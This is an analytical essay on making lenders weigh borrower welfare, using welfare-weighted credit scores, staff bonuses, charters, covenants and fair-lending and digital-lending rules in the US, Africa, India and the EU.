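A lender can learn that its loans harm some borrowers and keep making those loans, because nobody in the company loses anything by doing so. Changing that requires altering what the software maximises, what staff earn bonuses for, what owners and funders can demand, or what the law punishes.

### A score that counts the borrower's gain

A welfare-sensitive score weighs the loan's expected benefit to the borrower as well as the lender's expected profit. For each applicant, the lender estimates its profit, P, and how much better off the loan would leave the borrower, B. It approves the loan when

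P + w × B > 0,

where w is the profit it will give up for each extra dollar of benefit. Suppose three people in Lagos apply for the same loan.

| Applicant | Expected profit | Expected benefit | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −$2 | $30 | $1.00 | $28 |
| Bola | $6 | −$10 | $5.00 | −$4 |
| Chidi | −$4 | $12 | −$2.80 | $8 |

A lender that considers only profit approves Bola alone, earning $6 and leaving him $10 worse off. If it gives borrowers' benefit a weight of 0.1, it also approves Ada, so its profit falls to $4 while the total benefit to borrowers rises from −$10 to $20. With a weight of 1, it approves Ada and Chidi and refuses Bola. The total benefit is then $42, but the lender loses $6, which its other customers have to cover.

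Ada gets a loan once the weight reaches about 0.07, Chidi gets one at 0.33, and Bola loses his at 0.6. With a small weight, the lender therefore mostly adds people who narrowly miss the profit test and stand to gain a lot, and it turns profitable customers away only when the weight is larger.

The theory comes from *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz, Dean and colleagues, 2020). If the estimates of profit and benefit were both exact, no other rule could give borrowers more benefit for the same profit. When they are imperfect, the shortfall in the weighted total is at most the average error in predicted profit plus w times the average error in predicted benefit. At a weight of 0.1, an average error of $10 in predicted benefit adds at most $1 per applicant to the shortfall, so a lender can still safely use a poor benefit estimate if it keeps the weight low.

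Rolf and colleagues also used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to work out what a lender implicitly assumes about benefit when it narrows the gap in approval rates between groups. The implied benefit was zero for everyone except people fairly near the most profitable cut-off, so such a fairness rule can change decisions only for those applicants. A welfare-sensitive score could in principle change anyone's.

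### What it did with the Nigerian data

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) builds such a score from the Nigerian trial that approved some applicants at random. It measures benefit as the change in an index of depression symptoms and life satisfaction after about three months, and profit as the money repaid minus the money lent, since the researchers had no data on running costs. It predicts both from a single input, the applicant's existing credit score.

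Predicted profit rose with the credit score, while the clearest gains in well-being were among people with the lowest scores. The researchers then simulated different weights:

- Giving up 0.1 percent of profit raised the average benefit by 11 percent.
- Giving up 1 percent raised it by about 61 percent.
- Moving from a weight of about 0.1 to a weight of 1 cut profit by 27 percent and raised the benefit by almost 300 percent. (These weights apply to the paper's own units, not to dollars.)

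The first gains plausibly cost so little because a lender earns almost nothing on applicants near its cut-off, so it loses little by replacing them with others. But the percentage gains are less impressive than they look, because the average benefit under the most profitable policy was below zero and they start from a small base. A rise from 0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations, for example, would be a 300 percent gain, but few borrowers would notice it.

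The trial's design raises a more serious doubt. High scorers could get loans whether or not the lottery had picked them for automatic approval, so there were hardly any high scorers without a loan to compare them with. The finding that low scorers gain comes from a real experiment, so the evidence for approving Ada is better than the evidence for refusing Bola, which depends on the much less secure finding that profitable customers gain little or nothing.

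Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* suggests that lenders could consult a welfare score alongside the usual credit score. It also says that people with a positive welfare score would be more likely to repay. The Nigerian results suggest the opposite, and if the two scores did agree, a lender would have little need for the welfare score.

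### Why benefit is hard to predict

A lender can estimate benefit only by comparing groups, and estimates from small groups are imprecise. The Nigerian survey covered 984 people picked for automatic approval and 634 others. The margin of error for the average effect in a sample that size is about ±0.10 standard deviations. For a tenth of the sample it is about ±0.32, which is wider than the trial's headline gain of 0.28. Reducing the margin to ±0.10 for every tenth would take about 16,000 interviews in total.

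The same problem arises outside lending. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares helping the people at highest risk with helping those predicted to gain most. Real datasets often had too little information to predict who would gain. In simulations with better predictions, targeting by expected gain did better unless policymakers cared far more about high-risk people than about results.

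The neediest borrowers may not be the ones who gain most from a loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an unemployment insurance system that predicted how long people would stay out of work. Its predictions were better than those of earlier models, but they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. A lender should therefore test whether people with low incomes or high default risk benefit more from its loans before assuming that they do.

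Most lenders should probably start with a few broad groups. A lender could run its lottery separately for first-time borrowers and people who already owe money to another lender, then set one weight and one benefit estimate for each group. It also has to choose what to count as benefit. An income measure will favour people who borrow for a business, and a well-being measure taken after three months may favour people who feel relieved then but struggle to repay later.

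### Refusing a willing borrower

With a weight of 1, the lender turns Bola away for his own good, though he wants the loan and it would be profitable. This is paternalistic, which is a serious objection. Bola has information the model lacks, such as that he needs bus fare to get to a job interview. The −$10 is an average over people with similar records, some of whom gained.

The simplest reply is to count benefit only in an applicant's favour. The lender approves anyone who passes on either profit alone or the weighted score. With a weight of 1, it lends to all three applicants, makes no profit and produces $32 of benefit. Refusing Bola would produce $10 more benefit but leave the lender $6 worse off. Because the evidence on profitable customers is so weak, this seems the right rule to start with.

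Defenders of refusal can add that Bola may still borrow elsewhere, but this helps their case only if the next lender is no worse. A lottery partly deals with this. Applicants who lose the lottery can also go elsewhere, so the measured benefit already accounts for whatever they did instead. The estimate would no longer hold if every lender adopted the same score and Bola could not borrow anywhere else.

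Borrowers also make mistakes. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) examines pawnshop customers who could choose a fixed repayment schedule. Most of those who declined belonged to groups that would have saved a good deal by accepting. The researchers caution that a cheaper loan doesn't always leave someone better off, since flexibility may be worth paying for. They also found that requiring the schedule only of people predicted to gain would have led to only slightly fewer mistakes than requiring it of everyone. This is a reason to prefer simple rules for all customers, such as repayment in instalments, over predictions about each customer.

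So the objection seems strong when the predicted harm is slight or uncertain, and weak when a lender has good evidence that many people in a group end up evicted. Lenders already refuse people they think can't repay, and few call that an insult. Instead of refusing, a lender can offer a smaller loan or tell the applicant how earlier borrowers in the same position fared.

### What staff earn bonuses for

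A score governs only the decisions software makes, and people still choose whom to advertise to and how hard to pursue late payers. In the Philippine experiment, two banks trained loan officers to look for poor applicants, but the officers brought in richer ones who defaulted more often. Two years after the study period, Karlan and colleagues surveyed 68 of the banks' loan officers to find out why.

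Only three of the 68 officers had joined mainly to work on local development or welfare. Three-quarters said the job was more like bank work, and 9 percent said it was more like charity work. The officers thought borrowers with signs of poverty, such as many children or flimsy walls, were less profitable, although the banks' data showed no such link. They also did not think that poorer families gained more from a loan. The trained officers may therefore have used the poverty questions to screen out people they considered risky. This is partly guesswork, because the survey came late and only 17 of the 68 had taken part in the experiment.

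The measure had a flaw that other lenders could repeat. The ten questions work well for distinguishing the very poor from the slightly less poor, but nearly all the applicants were well above that range. Their incomes rose by more than a third, while their estimated chance of being poor hardly changed. A bank that tracked only that estimate would have missed the rise in income.

Karlan and colleagues conclude that managers may want to include social results in staff evaluations or separate the social work from ordinary lending. Their experiment didn't test either remedy. The officers lost their bonuses if more than 5 percent of their portfolio was at risk, so they had a financial reason not to act on a speech about the mission.

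Suppose a loan officer can sign up either four ordinary borrowers or two poor ones in a day, and earns $3 for each. A day spent looking for poor borrowers then costs the officer $6. To make up for this, the bank would have to add a bonus of at least $3 per poor borrower, which would tempt officers to record ordinary customers as poor. If inspectors visited one new borrower in ten at random, the penalty for a false entry would have to exceed $30 to deter this. The bonus would also give officers a reason to lend to any poor person they met, so the bank could hold back part of it until the borrower had repaid without taking out a new loan to do so.

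Bonuses also carry risks. Karlan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Giné, Mansuri and Shrestha in which financial incentives for a nonprofit microlender's front-line staff had negative social effects on clients. Fintech lenders employ few loan officers, but the same reasoning applies to a product manager whose targets are loan volume and charge-offs.

### Charters, certificates and loan contracts

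Owners can quickly rewrite a bonus scheme or drop a welfare score, so some lenders try to bind their owners through the company's legal form. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, a public benefit corporation names a social purpose in its charter. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects.

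The duty is hard to enforce. The company has to report to shareholders on its purpose every two years, but it doesn't need an outside audit. Borrowers can't sue over how the company balances its aims, because only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, have that right. Since 2020, an ordinary majority of shareholders has been able to vote to abandon the legal form.

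At Oportun, this form would have given directors a better legal defence for keeping the 36 percent cap. It would not have obliged them to keep it, and Findell could still have campaigned for board seats. The form does little to hold managers to a promise they don't want to keep. A foundation with a veto over specific changes, such as a higher maximum APR, would be a firmer safeguard. The veto has to be specific, because the public-purpose owners of Compartamos apparently never used their majority to lower its rates.

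The US Treasury certifies community development financial institutions, which can apply for federal grants and often find it easier to raise money from banks. A certified lender generally has to direct at least 60 percent of its financing to low-income or otherwise underserved markets, which makes certification a real outside check on a lender's reach. But returning customers count towards the 60 percent as much as new ones. Oportun, which the Treasury first certified in 2009, could halve its lending to new borrowers without affecting the share. Certification is also worth less if the grants stop. In March 2025 an executive order required the Treasury fund that issues the certificates to cut its work to the legal minimum.

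Funders can write social conditions, or covenants, into their loans. A bank might lower a lender's interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point as long as 30 percent of its lending goes to first-time borrowers. On Oportun's roughly $2.7 billion of debt, that discount would be worth about $7 million a year. Findell estimated that removing the cap was worth up to $66 million, so the discount wouldn't have changed the decision.

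A social covenant that lets the funder demand its money back is stronger on paper, but funders will hesitate to use it because doing so could bankrupt the lender. Ordinary covenants also limit losses, and a lender may breach that limit by taking on the new borrowers that the social covenant requires. Funders therefore need to set the two covenants together, for example by excluding a small pool of trial loans from the loss limit.

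Publishing targets is the cheapest way to hold a lender to both aims. A lender can commit to a maximum APR, a share of new borrowers or a quota for each income group, and name an outsider to check whether it complies. Oportun later loosened its APR cap, but because it had published a number, anyone could see when the loosening began.

### American discrimination law since 2025

Laws can also bind lenders that have made no promises. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and several other traits, and the CFPB's Regulation B spells out what that means. From 1977 the regulation recognised disparate impact (also called the effects test). A lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if its policy disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that no less harmful method could meet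 equally well.

Suppose a lender whose model uses phone brands refuses far more women than men, and another model predicts default equally well with a smaller gap. The effects test made it legally risky to keep the first model, so lenders had a reason to look for the second, as a dual mandate requires.

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that took effect on 21 July. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau's own page on the regulation, lists three changes:

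- The bureau now holds that the Act doesn't recognise disparate impact at all.
- The ban on discouraging applicants covers statements of intent to discriminate. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, a lender's choice of where to advertise or open branches no longer counts by itself.
- For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define a special purpose credit programme, which is a scheme that lends to a disadvantaged group whose members would otherwise go without.

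A for-profit programme that selects people by another protected trait, such as age, now needs evidence that each participant would otherwise have been refused credit because of that trait. Few lenders will find that worth the trouble. The rules for nonprofit programmes didn't change.

The CFPB argues that it has to follow the wording of the Act, which doesn't mention effects. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* answers that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the effects test, and that regulators of both parties applied it for decades. The history supports the critics, but the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB anyway, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), because the Act lacks the language that usually supports claims based on effects.

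Two lawsuits are under way. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 with three other plaintiffs, including two firms that test lenders' models for discrimination. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

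The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In August seven agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged special purpose credit programmes. Their *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (Federal Register, 2026) says that a general wish to remedy past discrimination can't justify policies based on race. Some banks had already closed their programmes, as Place (2026) reported in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*. ICBA, the community bankers' trade body, opposed the new limits and says in *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026) that they make the programmes less effective at widening credit in underserved areas.

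Much of the old law remains in force. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and so is deliberately using a neutral fact as a stand-in for race or sex. Lenders must still give reasons for refusals. NCLC notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law still applies. A national lender that stops testing its models therefore takes a legal risk, because the courts, the states or the next administration could still hold it to account.

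A for-profit lender can still favour people with low incomes, thin credit files or addresses in poor areas, because none of these is a protected trait. It should record why it chose these criteria. Lowering the approval cut-off in a neighbourhood because incomes there are low looks defensible, but the new rule forbids using the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race to reach a racial group.

Outsiders will also have less data for checking small-business lenders. Another CFPB rule, issued in May 2026, dropped prices and reasons for refusal from the data these lenders must report, and it left out very small loans and merchant cash advances. Lenders have until January 2028 to comply.

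### Kenya, Nigeria and India

Discrimination is a smaller part of the rules for phone lenders in poorer countries. Regulators there began with hidden prices and abusive collection.

Kenya's Digital Credit Providers Regulations of 2022 require app lenders to get a licence from the central bank and ban threats and calls to people in a borrower's contact list. Once a loan goes bad, further interest can't exceed the principal owed at that point. By mid-2025 the central bank had received more than 700 applications and licensed 126 lenders. The regulations don't apply to banks, so M-Shwari, the best-known product, comes under banking law instead.

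Nigeria's consumer protection commission issued digital lending regulations in July 2025. Lenders must register, disclose their terms and respect borrowers' privacy, and they may not automatically issue loans that people haven't requested. Fines can reach 100 million naira (about $65,000 at the time) or 1 percent of turnover, and the commission can bar directors for up to five years. For a large lender, the turnover fine and the possible ban on directors matter far more than the fixed fine.

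India's rules go furthest in settling who answers for what. Under the Reserve Bank's Digital Lending Directions of 2025:

- Money must pass directly between the borrower and the licensed lender, without going through the platform's account.
- The lender must state an APR that includes all charges, and give the borrower at least a day to cancel by repaying the principal and a proportionate share of the cost.
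- Apps may not read contact lists, call logs or files.
- The lender may not raise a credit limit unless the borrower asks.
- A platform may guarantee no more than 5 percent of a loan portfolio against default.

The limit on guarantees matters because the bank behind a platform would have little reason to check the loans if the platform covered every loss. The rule on credit limits removes one of the easiest ways to make a small borrower profitable.

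None of these rules requires evidence that borrowers gain. They also bind only lenders that regulators can find, and an unlicensed app can return under a new name within days of a ban. Checks on the scoring models are less developed. In August 2026, Business Standard called for Indian banks to test their models regularly for bias and to let customers get a meaningful human review.

### The EU's duties for credit scoring

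The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some checks on credit-scoring models. It classes software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for tools that detect fraud. The company that builds a score must check its training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that a person can oversee and override it. A lender that uses the score must monitor it, tell applicants about it, and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Applicants who are refused can ask the lender what part the score played. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

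The Act also lets companies use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. Coots and colleagues had to guess borrowers' race from names and addresses to audit the American platform, so using such data could make European audits more accurate.

The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Scoring systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to keep old models unchanged. Companies mostly assess their own scoring systems, and a model that finds people who will borrow repeatedly at high rates could pass every test.

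European borrowers have some protection in the meantime. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it. A revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human review of automated assessments. It also bars lenders from using social media data to assess applicants.

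### Which tool for which failure

| Tool | Failure it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare-sensitive score | The model picks profitable borrowers whatever the loan does to them | The lender has too little data to predict benefit |
| Bonuses for social results | Staff ignore the mission because only volume and repayment pay | Staff record customers as poorer than they are |
| Public benefit charter | Directors fear lawsuits if they give up profit | Shareholders replace the directors or drop the form |
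| Community development certificate | A lender claims to serve poor areas and lends elsewhere | It counts loans, whether or not borrowers gain |
| Social covenants | Investors reward a retreat to safer borrowers | The penalty is too small, or conflicts with limits on losses |
| Published targets | Outsiders can't tell whether the lender has drifted | The lender revises the target |
| Legal rate cap | Lenders charge far more than a loan costs them | Lenders drop borrowers who cost more than the cap allows |
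| Discrimination law | Policies shut out people by race, sex or age | US regulators now pursue only intentional cases |
| Digital lending rules | Hidden fees, abusive collection, partners who blame each other | Unlicensed apps ignore them |
| EU AI Act | Lenders use scores that nobody has tested or can explain | Old models stay exempt, and no test covers benefit |
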